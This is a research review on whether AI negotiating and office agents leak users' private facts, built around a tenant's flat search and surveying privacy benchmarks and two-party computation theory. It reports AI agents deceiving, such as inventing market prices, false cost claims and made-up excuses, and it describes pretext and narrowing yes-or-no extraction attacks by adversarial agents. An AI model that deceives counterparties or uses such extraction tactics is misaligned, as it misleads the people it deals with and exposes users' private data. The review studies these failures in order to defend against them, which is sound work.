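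These later harms are hard to estimate. Suppose that telling the landlord about the baby would win Alice some sympathy and $50 off the monthly rent, or $600 over a year. If the disclosure has a 5% chance of reaching her employer and losing her a promotion worth $10,000, she gains $100 on average. If the chance is 10%, she loses $400 on average. Her agent has no good way to tell these two cases apart, so any rule that weighs the gain against the harm would depend on a guess.

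The flatmate's credit record creates a different problem, because disclosing it could help Alice but harm the flatmate. Alice's agent could explain that she is moving alone because her flatmate has bad credit, which would make her look reliable by comparison. An agent that considers only Alice's interests has no reason to withhold this, and even a perfect estimate of the disclosure's value to her would lead it to the wrong decision. Protecting the flatmate requires something else, such as the norms of contextual integrity or a filter that withholds the record from Alice's agent.

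Training agents to seek an advantage can teach them to deceive. After the imitation stage, SocialRL's Craigslist buyer referred to market prices in 29.6% of its messages, up from 3.7%. It had no information about market prices and made up some of the references. In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, training on profit reduced honesty by about 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers, though deception was not part of the reward. They conclude that developers will need honesty constraints, changes to the reward or specific training against deception before deploying such agents.

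Deception can also harm the agent's own principal. In one negotiation described by Erdogan and colleagues, a seller whose cost was $22.40 claimed that an offer of $25 was below its cost. It then refused $26 on the same grounds, and the two sides made no deal. If agents often invented priorities to trade them away, the landlord's agent would have less reason to believe Alice's agent when it truthfully said that the moving date mattered most.

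## Whether agents keep secrets when told to

The simplest way to protect Alice's secrets would be to tell her agent not to reveal them. If the agent reliably obeyed, she would need no filters, cryptography or random bids, and it could still use everything it knows to bargain. The case for keeping the flatmate's credit record away from the agent is much stronger if agents often leak secrets despite such instructions. Researchers have tested this several times since late 2025, with results ranging from almost perfect secrecy to leaks in most conversations.

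### Negotiations without an attacker

MAGPIE provides the most direct measurement of how telling agents to keep secrets affects what they leak. Juneja and colleagues published this set of simulated negotiations in October 2025. Each of its 200 tasks has three to seven agents with conflicting goals, who can write to the whole group or privately to one another and make proposals. The talks end when every agent accepts the same proposal, or after ten rounds. No agent is set up to extract secrets.

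Juneja and colleagues ran the negotiations under two conditions. In one, each agent received a profile that mixed shareable and private facts without labeling them. In the other, the agent's instructions also named the facts to keep secret and the penalties for disclosing them. The table shows the share of private facts that leaked, along with each model's release year.

| Model | All leaks, not told | All leaks, told | Full leaks, not told | Full leaks, told |
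|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 35.1% | 25.0% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 39.5% | 32.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 56.0% | 50.7% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 61.4% | 56.0% | 12.6% | 8.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate when it is told to keep the facts secret, but the table shows this is its rate without that instruction.

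Telling agents to keep facts private reduced leaks for every model, though not by much. Leaks fell by more than a quarter for GPT-5 and by about a tenth for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Juneja and colleagues ran each negotiation only once and report no margins of error, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Most of the remaining leaks were partial. Even with the instruction, GPT-5 fully disclosed one private fact in twenty and partly disclosed or hinted at another four in twenty.

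If Alice's agent leaked each of her four private facts independently at GPT-5's rate, the chance of at least one leaking would be 82% without an instruction to keep them secret. The instruction would lower that chance only to 68%.

These tasks are unusually hard, however, because the secrets affect what each agent needs from the deal. In one, seven officials have to agree on a plan before a hurricane arrives. The governor officially has a $20 million emergency fund, but has secretly spent nearly all of it on pensions and can contribute at most $2 million. The head of the federal relief agency has a confidential forecast that the storm may turn north, so she needs $5 million and 50 vehicles set aside. Both have to push for what they need while hiding the reason, and the other agents will naturally ask why.

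Juneja and colleagues deliberately made the secrets easy to leak, asking the model that wrote the tasks for "a very easy to spill scenario". No model reached agreement in more than 13.5% of negotiations, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did, so most agents had all ten rounds to leak something. Shorter negotiations might not have helped much, though, since GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 often leaked a large part of their secrets by the second or third round.

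MAGPIE's results therefore apply better to some of Alice's secrets than to others. The date her lease ends is like the governor's empty fund, because it determines how long she can hold out. The flatmate's credit record does not affect what her agent should ask for, so the agent has less reason to mention it.

### Requests with a plausible reason

A landlord's agent might also try to get the facts. CONVERSE (Gomaa et al., November 2025) tests assistants against an agent that represents a travel agency, an estate agency or an insurance adviser. That agent has real options to offer, and the assistant has to work with it to complete the user's task. Each of the 611 attempts to extract a private fact includes a reason that makes the request sound relevant. For example, the estate agent asks a couple about their retirement plans, supposedly to find a home that suits an active life.

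The benchmark sorts the targets into three kinds by how closely they relate to the task. One home buyer's email contains all three. The couple need two or three bedrooms and have money for the closing costs, which the estate agent may know in general terms. They also plan to have children and have booked a fertility appointment, which is related to the move but private. The father's new job title is unrelated to the move. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

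| Kind of fact | Insurance | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in general terms, private in detail | 94% | 91% |
| Related to the task but private | 83% | 78% |
| Unrelated to the task | 58% | 72% |

The least certain figures are the 58% for unrelated facts in insurance (a margin of 18 points) and the 78% for related private facts in property (a margin of 15 points). Still, the assistant did worst where it had to share something. It revealed health information in 96% of attempts when arranging insurance and 50% when buying a home. A request for medical details sounds normal coming from an insurer, and the assistant seems to have assumed that it was legitimate for that reason.

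In several of these conversations that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the other agent usually began with useful suggestions and made its improper request in the second or third turn, often citing a "standard protocol" or a safety rule. In one case it asked about recent purchases of outdoor equipment for a "safety assessment". The assistant listed the dates, prices and shops, when it could have said only that the user had her own climbing and diving gear. It did not ask who required the assessment, and it could not have checked the answer.

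A landlord's agent could do the same to Alice. After finding her three good flats, it might say that the referencing company needs the exact date her current lease ends. To her agent, this would look like a routine request from a cooperative partner.

These results show how well pretexts work, but not how much an instruction to keep secrets would help, because Gomaa and colleagues did not compare assistants with and without one. The conversations also involve little haggling. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests pretexts on agents that negotiate within limits set by their users. When the other side used a pretext to ask for a private fact or limit, the agents supplied it in 2% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The best of the 17 models, Gemma 4 26B from 2026, represented its user faithfully in 75% of all scenarios. A simple rule-based program with only the agent's information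 did so in 92%, so most of the failures were avoidable.

### Written policies

The most encouraging results come from a test in which the user writes down what to protect. In *POLAR-Bench*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models a task, a privacy policy and a document about a user. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, then tried to obtain both the facts needed for the task and the protected facts, which typically numbered about six. The 7,852 cases cover ten fields, including housing.

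GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, withheld 99.9% of the protected facts while still sharing 85% of the facts needed for the task. GLM-5.1, also from 2026, withheld 99.3% and shared 90%. SmolLM3-3B and Ministral-3-3B, two small models from 2025 that can run on a user's own device, disclosed slightly more than half of the protected facts.

Zheng and colleagues varied the type of policy and the method of attack separately. A policy could list the protected facts by name, describe them by category, allow disclosure under certain conditions, allow it only in general terms, or conflict with the task. This made surprisingly little difference. Averaged over all the models, the share of protected facts withheld ranged only from 79% to 83%. The way the other side asked mattered far more:

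| Method | Protected facts withheld |
|---|---|
| One direct request for everything | 90% |
| A claim that the policy no longer applies | 87% |
| A claim to be an auditor, clinician or similar | 83% |
| Questions that narrow gradually over several turns | 78% |
| A series of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions | 66% |

An agent that refuses to say how much Alice can pay might still answer "Would $2,900 be out of the question?" and "What about $2,950?" *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* includes a sample conversation that shows the easier case, in which a buyer asks directly for the lowest price a car's owner would accept, then asks again for "the bottom line", and the seller's agent refuses both times. A test with only such direct questions would make agents look much safer than they are.

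The scores in POLAR-Bench also leave out hints, because a program searches the conversation for the protected values and, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, misses paraphrases. In one of their sample conversations, the protected facts include a customer's address in Geneva, an American Express card ending in 1098, and the fact that the customer had contacted support five times that month. The agent revealed that the customer was in Switzerland, had paid with an Amex card and had contacted support "multiple times this month", yet it received a perfect privacy score. Some of those general statements might be acceptable, but a judge that counted hints, as MAGPIE's does, could well have recorded three partial leaks. POLAR-Bench's program would also not count "she has to be out in three weeks" as disclosing the date on Alice's lease.

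The 99.9% means GPT-5.4 almost never revealed the exact value. That is an impressive result for a bank card number or the flatmate's credit score, where the harm comes from revealing the exact value. It is weaker evidence about a pregnancy or a limit, which a landlord can exploit without the exact words or figure. The test also has no version without a policy, so it can't show how much of the secrecy came from the policy.

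### Telling the agent how to decide

Besides naming secrets, an instruction can give the agent a procedure for deciding what to include, which helps when the user hasn't foreseen every private fact. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested this on agents that operate a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps. In their benchmark, AgentCIBench, the user asks the agent to send something to somebody, with no bargaining and no one trying to extract information. In one of the 117 scenarios, a colleague wants to know when the user is busy. Claude Opus 4.7 sent her only the times, while another agent also sent the appointment titles, including "Oncology Follow-up / MRI Results".

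Twelve of the 15 agents that Goel and Gurevych tested in May 2026 leaked information in more than half of the scenarios. They then tried three additions to the instructions on three models from 2026. The first told the agent to read and include only what the request required. The second gave it a checklist of questions, such as whether each detail was necessary and suitable for the recipient. The third made it write down, before composing the message, who the recipient was and what they could properly be told.

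| Model | Tasks with a leak, before | Tasks with a leak, after | Everything needed was shared, before | Everything needed was shared, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16% | 6–8% | 81% | 87–93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 11–17% | 44% | 74–84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92% | 29–35% | 64% | 71–84% |

Across the three models, leakage fell by about two thirds, from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, depending on which of the three additions was used. These figures count only the tasks that an agent attempted. The agents also became more useful, as the share of scenarios in which they passed on everything the recipient needed rose by 16 to 23 percentage points, again depending on the addition.

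Improving both at once is unusual, and it suggests that the agents had been careless about what they selected. If they had only become more cautious, they would have left out more of the needed facts too. The first addition also ended with an order to complete the task and not refuse, which explains part of the gain in usefulness, because GPT-5.4 had refused or deflected about 42% of the scenarios in the main test.

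The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Goel and Gurevych used an automated search to find scenarios that made other models leak, so there was a lot of leakage to remove. An appendix also lists a smaller effect for the defences, from 65% to 40%, without explaining how it relates to the main result. The researchers tested the additions only in a simplified version, in which the agent read the apps' contents as text and wrote one message. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to click through the apps itself, without any addition, it leaked in 6 of the 14 tasks (43%) where it got far enough to count, compared with 14% in the simplified version.

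The additions would probably help Alice most with facts her agent would otherwise mention carelessly, such as the midwife's appointment in a calendar invitation. They would help less if a landlord's agent gave a false reason for needing a detail, because the checklist depends on her agent judging correctly whether the detail is necessary.

### Why the results differ

The same model's leak rate can vary widely between tests, so differences between models can't explain the whole range of results. GPT-5 leaked 25% of its secrets in MAGPIE when told to protect them, but 85% of the attempts in CONVERSE succeeded against it. GPT-5.4 disclosed about 0.1% of protected facts in POLAR-Bench but leaked in 38% of the tasks it attempted in AgentCIBench.

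Some of the gap arises because the benchmarks count leaks differently. POLAR-Bench reports the share of protected facts that an agent discloses, while AgentCIBench fails the agent on a task if it discloses even one forbidden item. Under AgentCIBench's rule, an agent that leaked 5% of protected facts would fail about 26% of tasks with six such facts each, if the leaks were independent. POLAR-Bench also doesn't count hints, which make up most of the leaks in MAGPIE. GPT-5's leak rate in MAGPIE drops to 5% when only full leaks count.

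The clarity of the instruction also matters. GPT-5.4 had a policy telling it what to protect in POLAR-Bench, but in AgentCIBench it had to work out which items on a to-do list were unsuitable for a manager. Even a clear instruction can fail to protect a fact it was meant to cover. *Trilemma* (November 2026) gave workplace agents two private facts from the same message thread: that an employee wanted to avoid a colleague called Bob, and that the employee was unprepared for a task. Instructions to keep such messages confidential protected the first fact much better than the second. Across three strengths of instruction, 25%, 12% and 16% of agents running on seven open-weight models still disclosed the lack of preparation, because they regarded it as appropriate to share about their own employee. Similarly, Alice's agent could keep her "medical information" secret but see no harm in asking about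 room for a cot.

The pressure to explain a choice can also lead agents to reveal secrets. In *Trilemma*'s main experiment, 41 of the 135 agents that chose one of the tasks revealed the wish to avoid Bob, although their instructions told them not to disclose personal information. They usually gave it as the reason for turning down the other task. Before posting, agents tended to check that the message named no one, but not what a colleague could infer from it. Stronger instructions made the agents more deceptive. An agent that may not give the real reason can invent one instead of declining to explain.

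The failures in *Loyal Agents* (2026) have a similar cause. The agents made legitimate requests but added supporting facts that nobody had asked for. For example, the harmless request "Could we sign this week?" becomes a leak when the agent adds "as her lease is ending". MAGPIE constantly puts agents under pressure to justify their requests, because they have to argue for positions whose real basis is secret. An agent that fills in a form or summarises a support case has much less to justify.

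Longer conversations give all of these causes more time to operate. Sharma and colleagues found that leakage rose as much as threefold from one turn to six. A test with a single message can therefore overstate how reliable an instruction would be in a long negotiation.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these benchmarks compares an agent told to keep a fact secret with an agent that never had the fact, in the same negotiation. That comparison would show whether Alice needs structural protection. Goel and Gurevych came closest when they had a separate model remove private items from each message before it went out. Across all tasks, the filter reduced leakage to 10%, slightly below the 12.5% to 15.4% with the added instructions. But it removed so much needed information that only 22.5% of the messages were complete. The filter did not know what the task was, though, so this is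 weak evidence about how a well-designed filter would perform.

A better experiment would use three versions of Alice's agent, all running on the same current model. The first would know all her private facts and have no instructions about them. The second would know the same facts but have a written policy and a procedure for checking each message. The third would know only what the task needed, such as "two bedrooms" and a moving date. For each version, the landlord's agent would behave normally in some negotiations and use pretexts and series of yes-or-no questions in others.

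The third agent would not know Alice's limit, only a lower threshold above which it must consult her, as Liu's benchmark suggests. Researchers would vary Alice's facts from one negotiation to the next and train a program to guess them from the transcripts. They would also record the rents and how often the two sides agreed. If the program guessed whether Alice was pregnant no better from the second agent's transcripts than from the third's, the instruction would have been enough to keep that fact secret.

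Whether an agent keeps a secret when told to could easily depend on the fact it is asked to hide. Showing that an instruction is reliable would also take many negotiations. If 300 independent negotiations passed without a leak, the researchers could be 95% confident only that the true leak rate was below about 1%. A 1% risk might be acceptable to Alice, who rents one flat, but a company whose agent negotiates 10,000 leases a year could have about 100 leaks at that rate.

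## Whether more capable models leak less

More capable models might be less likely to leak Alice's secrets, because they should be better at seeing through a landlord's pretext and realising that asking about room for a cot reveals a pregnancy. CIMemories offers some support for this, since larger models broke its privacy norms less often, according to *CI-Work*. But more capable models might also leak more, because an agent that is better at its task finds and uses more facts, and so discloses more of everything, including secrets.

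A third possibility is that ability has little effect on discretion. In *From Black and White to Gray*, Mireshghallah writes that models' scores on mathematics and coding have risen rapidly, but that models have not improved on the hardest tier of ConfAIde. A computer can run code to see whether it works, but questions about what to share often have no single correct answer. They also call for different skills, such as choosing how much detail to give and when to hold back.

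### Evidence that better agents leak more

CONVERSE, the benchmark in which travel, estate and insurance agents use pretexts, seems to support the second view. Across its three domains, attempts to extract private facts succeeded 84.7% of the time against GPT-5 and 37.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 also completed more of the required plan, 96.6% compared with 82.8%. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that models that personalise plans better are easier to exploit.

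The other models fit this pattern less well. OpenAI's o3-mini completed less of the plan than Gemini 2.5 Flash (74.3%) but leaked far more often (60.4%). Of the seven models Gomaa and colleagues tested on the travel tasks, three completed more than 95% of the plan, and Grok 3 completed the most, at 99.1%. Attempts succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-5, 68.0% against Grok 3 and 55.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.

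*CI-Work* found a similar but weak correlation (0.40), among nine models doing office tasks, between the share of needed facts that an agent passed on and the share of sensitive facts that it leaked. Grok-3 passed on 95% of the needed facts and leaked 26.7% of the sensitive ones, while GPT-5 passed on 93% and leaked only 11.2%. The errors included revealing a walk-away price during a negotiation, the mistake Alice has most reason to fear. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger versions passed on more of what the recipient needed and also leaked more.

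### Conversations between two agents

Sharma and colleagues make the strongest claim for a link between capability and leakage. In *Loose Lips* (October 2026), they paired each of the ten users from CIMemories with each of the other nine for 49 tasks, for a total of 4,410 dialogues. One of the tasks was a negotiation with a landlord. Seven open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters played the sender, whose secrets could leak, and five played the recipient. The table shows the senders' averages over six turns.

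| Sender | Needed facts shared | Improper facts revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 40.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 33.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 27.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 0.9% |

The models rank in almost the same order for needed facts shared as for improper facts revealed, and Sharma and colleagues describe this link as a structural feature of current agents. However, Llama 3.1 70B shared more of the needed facts than either version of Qwen3-8B and revealed fewer improper ones. Model size doesn't explain the order, since the two smallest Qwen models leaked the most but the larger Llama model leaked more than the smaller one.

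A more basic problem is that "completeness", the measure of success here, only measures how many of the needed facts an agent shares. An agent that chose at random whether to share each fact in Alice's file would share about half of the needed facts and half of the improper ones. If it shared three facts in four instead, it would score about 75% on both, without being any better at finding her a flat. The results therefore show that models that share more of what they should also share more of what they shouldn't, but they are weaker evidence about ability. CONVERSE measures how much of the plan an agent completes, which is closer to what Alice would mean by a capable agent.

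The leakage rates are low partly because they exclude hints and partial disclosures, but even a low rate can mean several leaked secrets. If an agent had 100 facts about a user that it shouldn't share with a landlord, a 4% rate would mean it disclosed four of them.

### Similar ability, different leakage

Results from newer and larger models are better evidence against a fixed link between sharing everything needed and leaking. Among the 15 computer-using agents that Goel and Gurevych tested, the correlation between the two was 0.49, which could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Gemini 3.1 Pro shared everything needed in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 shared everything needed in 81.2% and leaked in 14.0% of the scenarios it attempted. The two models differed much less in how often they shared everything needed than in how often they leaked.

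Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models released as late as September 2026. Their benchmark, AgentCIScope, has 936 tasks in which an agent reads from and writes to applications such as email, calendars and Slack. They made 12 agents by combining eight models with four *frameworks*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The table shows nine of these agents.

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
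|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6, OpenAI Agents SDK | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
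| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All 12 agents completed between 94% and 99% of the tasks, but their leakage rates differed by more than 60 percentage points. Within the Claude family, the more successful model also leaked less. Claude Opus 5's leakage rate was 11 percentage points higher with the OpenClaw framework than with Claude Code, although its completion rate barely changed.

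These rates don't predict how often Alice's agent would leak. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to tempt agents into oversharing, and kept only those on which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. In one task, a recruiter told the agent to write a hiring update for an engineering manager using the source's wording, and GPT-6 Astra included a note about an applicant's criminal record. The tasks also have no counterpart trying to get a better deal.

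Averaged over the 12 agents, credit card details leaked 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7%. Agents seem to recognise information that looks sensitive whatever the setting. Alice's limit looks more like a preference than a card number, so a capable agent might protect it less carefully.

Developers' general safety results don't show whether more capable models leak less. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when it works as an agent. But an agent can also leak information in response to harmless requests, such as a request for a hiring update or a landlord's question about a moving date.

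### Longer conversations

Sharma and colleagues report a threefold rise in leakage between one turn and six, but it occurred in only one of the three models they compared. Without a privacy instruction, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's rate went from about 1.6% to 4.9%. Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 40% from a very low base, and Qwen3-8B's did not rise. Most models leaked the most in the first turn or two and less in each later one, so the total grew more slowly as the conversation went on.

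AgentCIScope also provides little evidence that longer tasks in themselves cause more leakage. For most agents, the average share of protected facts that leaked changed by less than 5% between the shortest and longest fifths of tasks by number of steps. Repeating a task had a larger effect. The share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher over five runs than in a single run.

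These results are compatible if leakage depends on how many chances the agent has to disclose something. The landlord sees only the agent's messages, so an agent that takes thirty steps to read Alice's mail and sends one message has fewer chances to leak than one that reads a single page and sends six. A more capable agent might therefore leak less if it reached a deal in fewer messages.

### Changing discretion without changing ability

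The strongest evidence that leakage depends on more than ability comes from training the same model in different ways. For *Privacy Collapse*, researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally effective responses. In one, the assistant asked before using information from emails or files. In the other, it decided what was relevant and used it without asking. Neither set of responses contained a privacy violation.

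Models trained on the cautious responses did almost as well as before on PrivacyLens. The accuracy of models trained on the proactive responses fell by an average of 70%, although the test's situations were unrelated to the training. On CIMemories, their accuracy fell by about 15%.

Ordinary training data had milder effects of the same kind. Training on emotional conversations or customer support lowered two models' PrivacyLens accuracy by 17% to 24%, while training on school mathematics made almost no difference. After the first two kinds of training, the models did as well as before or better on a test of general knowledge, and their scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%. A model can therefore become much less discreet without a clear drop in its scores on standard tests of ability and safety.

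Training can also make a model leak less. Park and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on CIMemories. Over 48 tasks, the untrained model revealed at least once about 26% of the facts it should have withheld, while the trained model revealed less than 5%. That measure doesn't show whether the model stayed useful. But the small bargaining model that Hua and colleagues trained got much better prices and mentioned its target price far less often, so a model can get better at bargaining while leaking less.

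When Sharma and colleagues told Qwen3-4B-Thinking to protect personal information, its leakage over six turns fell from about 4.9% to 2.8%. The instruction hardly changed completeness across all seven models.

### Why a better agent might leak more

The studies suggest three reasons why more capable agents might sometimes leak more. The first is that they use more facts. *CI-Work* reports that small models often miss sensitive details in long documents, and so can't leak them. In the same study, when the documents were longer and more detailed, GPT-5 passed on more of the needed facts but also leaked more. In PrivacyPeek, agents that finished more tasks tended to fetch more data they didn't need. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Goel and Gurevych gave every agent the same information as text and still found very large differences in leakage.

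Another reason is that developers train capable models to be eager to help. The two versions in *Privacy Collapse* could do the task equally well but differed in when they would use information. Pressure from the user has a similar effect. When *CI-Work* had users stress the importance of a task and ask for thorough work, GPT-5 leaked more. When the users also listed sources to consult, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled, while GPT-5 passed on fewer of the needed facts. Alice could likewise cause leaks by telling her agent to do whatever it takes to get the flat.

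The third is that capable models often reason at length before they answer, which gives them more chances to bring up private facts and connect them. The evidence on this conflicts, even for a single model. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised its leakage slightly in *Loose Lips* and from 74% to 84% in *Beyond Refusal* (2026), which tests whether models reveal sensitive facts by inference. But in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), reasoning reduced leaks in the model's answers from 55% to 42%.

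Reasoning may help a model pursue whatever goal it has, which would reconcile these results. With no privacy safeguard, it helped Qwen3-8B infer more. When *Beyond Refusal* had the model edit its own answer for privacy, reasoning reduced leakage from 47% to 42% and made the answers more useful. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* also gave its models a confidentiality rule. But the benefit can be small. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), the average leakage of four models fell only from 89.4% to 81.4% with reasoning turned on.

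Secrets can also appear in a model's reasoning. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM*, Qwen3-8B exposed protected information in 65% of replies when the reasoning was counted along with the answer. The landlord's agent would not normally see the reasoning, but *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that models sometimes fail to separate their reasoning from their answer and that an attacker can force private reasoning into the reply.

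### An experiment to tell them apart

An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying one thing at a time. Researchers would take a small and a large model from the same family and train a cautious and a proactive version of each, using paired responses like those in *Privacy Collapse*. Each version would negotiate for Alice with either her whole mailbox or a one-page list of the same relevant facts, including the private ones. Researchers would test each setup with reasoning on and off, for a total of eight conditions per model.

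If the large model leaked more only when it had the whole mailbox, its better use of long documents would be the likely cause. If it leaked more only with reasoning turned on, the reasoning would be the cause. Willingness is harder to isolate, because the large model may have been more inclined to help from the start. If the gap between the models disappeared once both had learned to be equally cautious, that would suggest willingness was the cause. The researchers should judge ability by the rent and how well the flat suits Alice, so that an agent gets no credit just for talking more.

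Studies of whether more capable models leak less should also measure how well a program can guess the secret from an agent's replies, not just count the facts the agent states. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when models correctly refused to disclose a secret, their harmless replies contained information about it. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

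That result also means the landlord's agent matters to the experiment. In *Loose Lips*, average leakage stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% whichever model the recipient used, but those recipients were not trying to extract anything. If Alice has a better model, the landlord may have one too, so the researchers would need to vary both models' ability.

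## How much must be revealed to reach a good deal

The landlord can infer from a signed rent of $2,700 that Alice's limit is at least that much, however discreet her agent was. But if the landlord's agent also worked out that her limit is exactly $3,000, it couldn't have done so from the rent alone, and a better agent might have kept that secret. The avoidable leakage lies in what the whole conversation reveals beyond what the rent reveals.

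### The privacy approximation ratio

Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Schapira (2009), in *Approximate Privacy*, express this difference as a single number, the *privacy approximation ratio*:

ratio = input pairs that fit the outcome ÷ input pairs that fit the whole conversation

An input pair is one possible figure for each side. A ratio of 1 means the conversation revealed nothing beyond the outcome, and a ratio of 4 means it cut the remaining possibilities to a quarter.

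One of their examples is finding which of two numbers is larger. To apply it to the flat, let the numbers run from 0 to 7, where 0 stands for $2,000 and each step adds $200. Alice's limit of $3,000 is then 5, and the landlord's floor of $2,400 is 2. The agents check only whether the limit is at least as high as the floor. Of the 64 possible pairs, 36 give a "yes" and 28 give a "no".

With repeated halving, each agent says whether its figure is in the lower or upper half of the range. If both name the same half, they divide it again, and they stop once their answers differ. Here Alice's agent says "upper" (4 to 7) and the landlord's agent says "lower" (0 to 3), so one question is enough. Sixteen pairs of figures fit these answers, so the ratio for an eavesdropper is 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25.

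The landlord's agent also knows its own floor. A "yes" alone would leave it with six possible limits for Alice (2 to 7), and the conversation leaves four (4 to 7), so its ratio is 1.5. The ratio is higher when Alice's limit and the landlord's floor are close. If the floor were $2,800 (4), the answers would differ only on the third question. The landlord's agent would then know that Alice's limit is exactly 5, whereas a "yes" alone would have left four possibilities.

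The table gives the average ratio over all 64 pairs. The figures for halving come from formulas by Feigenbaum and colleagues, and the other rows follow from the same definition.

| Method | Landlord learning the limit | Alice learning the floor | Eavesdropper learning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent states her limit and the landlord's agent answers yes or no | 5.4 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Repeated halving | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
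| A trusted third party announces only the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving protects Alice from the landlord better than a plain statement does, but it reveals more to an eavesdropper. Without encryption or random choices, no method can average below 7.6 against an eavesdropper.

The advantage of halving over simply stating the limit grows with the number of possible figures. With 1,024 possible rents a dollar apart, the average ratio against the landlord is 6 for halving and about 683 for stating the limit. These averages assume that every pair of figures is equally likely, and the ratio is much higher for some pairs. If both figures are the lowest possible, for instance, the agents can't finish until they have identified one of them exactly. Feigenbaum and colleagues use this to prove that, for 1,024 rents, every such method has a worst-case ratio of at least 32.

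A lot can leak even when the ratio is low, because the ratio measures only what is revealed beyond the outcome. With halfway pricing, each party can work out the other's figure from the rent and its own figure. Whenever they made a deal, the ratio between the two parties would therefore be 1 even if the agents read both figures aloud. So the choice of pricing rule can matter more than how discreetly the agents apply it.

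### What two parties cannot compute privately

Better questions would not remove all the extra leakage. *Revealing Additional Information in Two-Party Computations* (Jakoby and Lískiewicz) presents a theorem, proved independently by Kushilevitz and Beaver, about which functions two parties can compute while revealing only the result. The theorem assumes that the parties follow the rules but try to learn what they can, and that they have unlimited computing power, so the protocol can't rely on codes that are only hard to break.

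Suppose Alice and the landlord want to know only whether they are both free on Tuesday at 3. If Alice's agent first says whether she is free, a busy landlord learns her availability, although the answer would have been "no" either way. The reverse can happen if the landlord's agent goes first. Someone has to send the first informative message, so one side risks revealing more than the answer does. The question "Is exactly one of us free?" doesn't have this problem, because each side can deduce the other's availability from the answer and its own calendar.

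Comparing a limit with a floor fails for the same reason, as four cases show.

| | Floor $2,700 | Floor $2,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit $2,800 | yes | no |
| Limit $3,000 | yes | yes |

Two rows are linked if they have the same answer in some column, and two columns are linked if they have the same answer in some row. Here the $2,700 column links the rows and the $3,000 row links the columns, yet the answers are not all the same. The theorem is that two parties can compute a function privately if and only if its table contains no block like this one, where the answers differ but links or chains of links connect all the rows to each other and all the columns to each other. Jakoby and Lískiewicz note that most functions fail this test.

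It is harder to say how much extra information must leak. *Privacy, additional information and communication* (Bar-Yehuda, Chor and colleagues, 1993) proved bounds on the minimum. But Jakoby and Lískiewicz showed that measures from that work give the same score to "Are we both free?" and "Is exactly one of us free?", although only the second can be answered privately. They proposed another measure that is zero exactly when a question can be answered privately.

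Garbled circuits avoid the theorem because they only have to be secure against adversaries with limited computing power. In practice, then, comparing two figures needs to reveal only the result, and revealing that result is also what kept ε from being small in a two-party deal. This assumes that both sides enter their true figures, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that no scheme can ensure this without either an outside subsidy or the loss of some worthwhile deals.

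### How much scheduling agents reveal

CalBench, the May 2026 scheduling benchmark by Zou and colleagues, tests a longer task. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots. Five meetings arrive one at a time, each involving three of the agents. A slot may be free, permanently blocked, or taken by an earlier meeting or an errand that the agent can move for a penalty. The agents exchange messages and then enter the meeting in their own calendars. The meeting counts as scheduled only if all three choose the same slot and earlier meetings stay consistent. The penalty is the same for every errand in half of the 90 tasks and varies in the rest.

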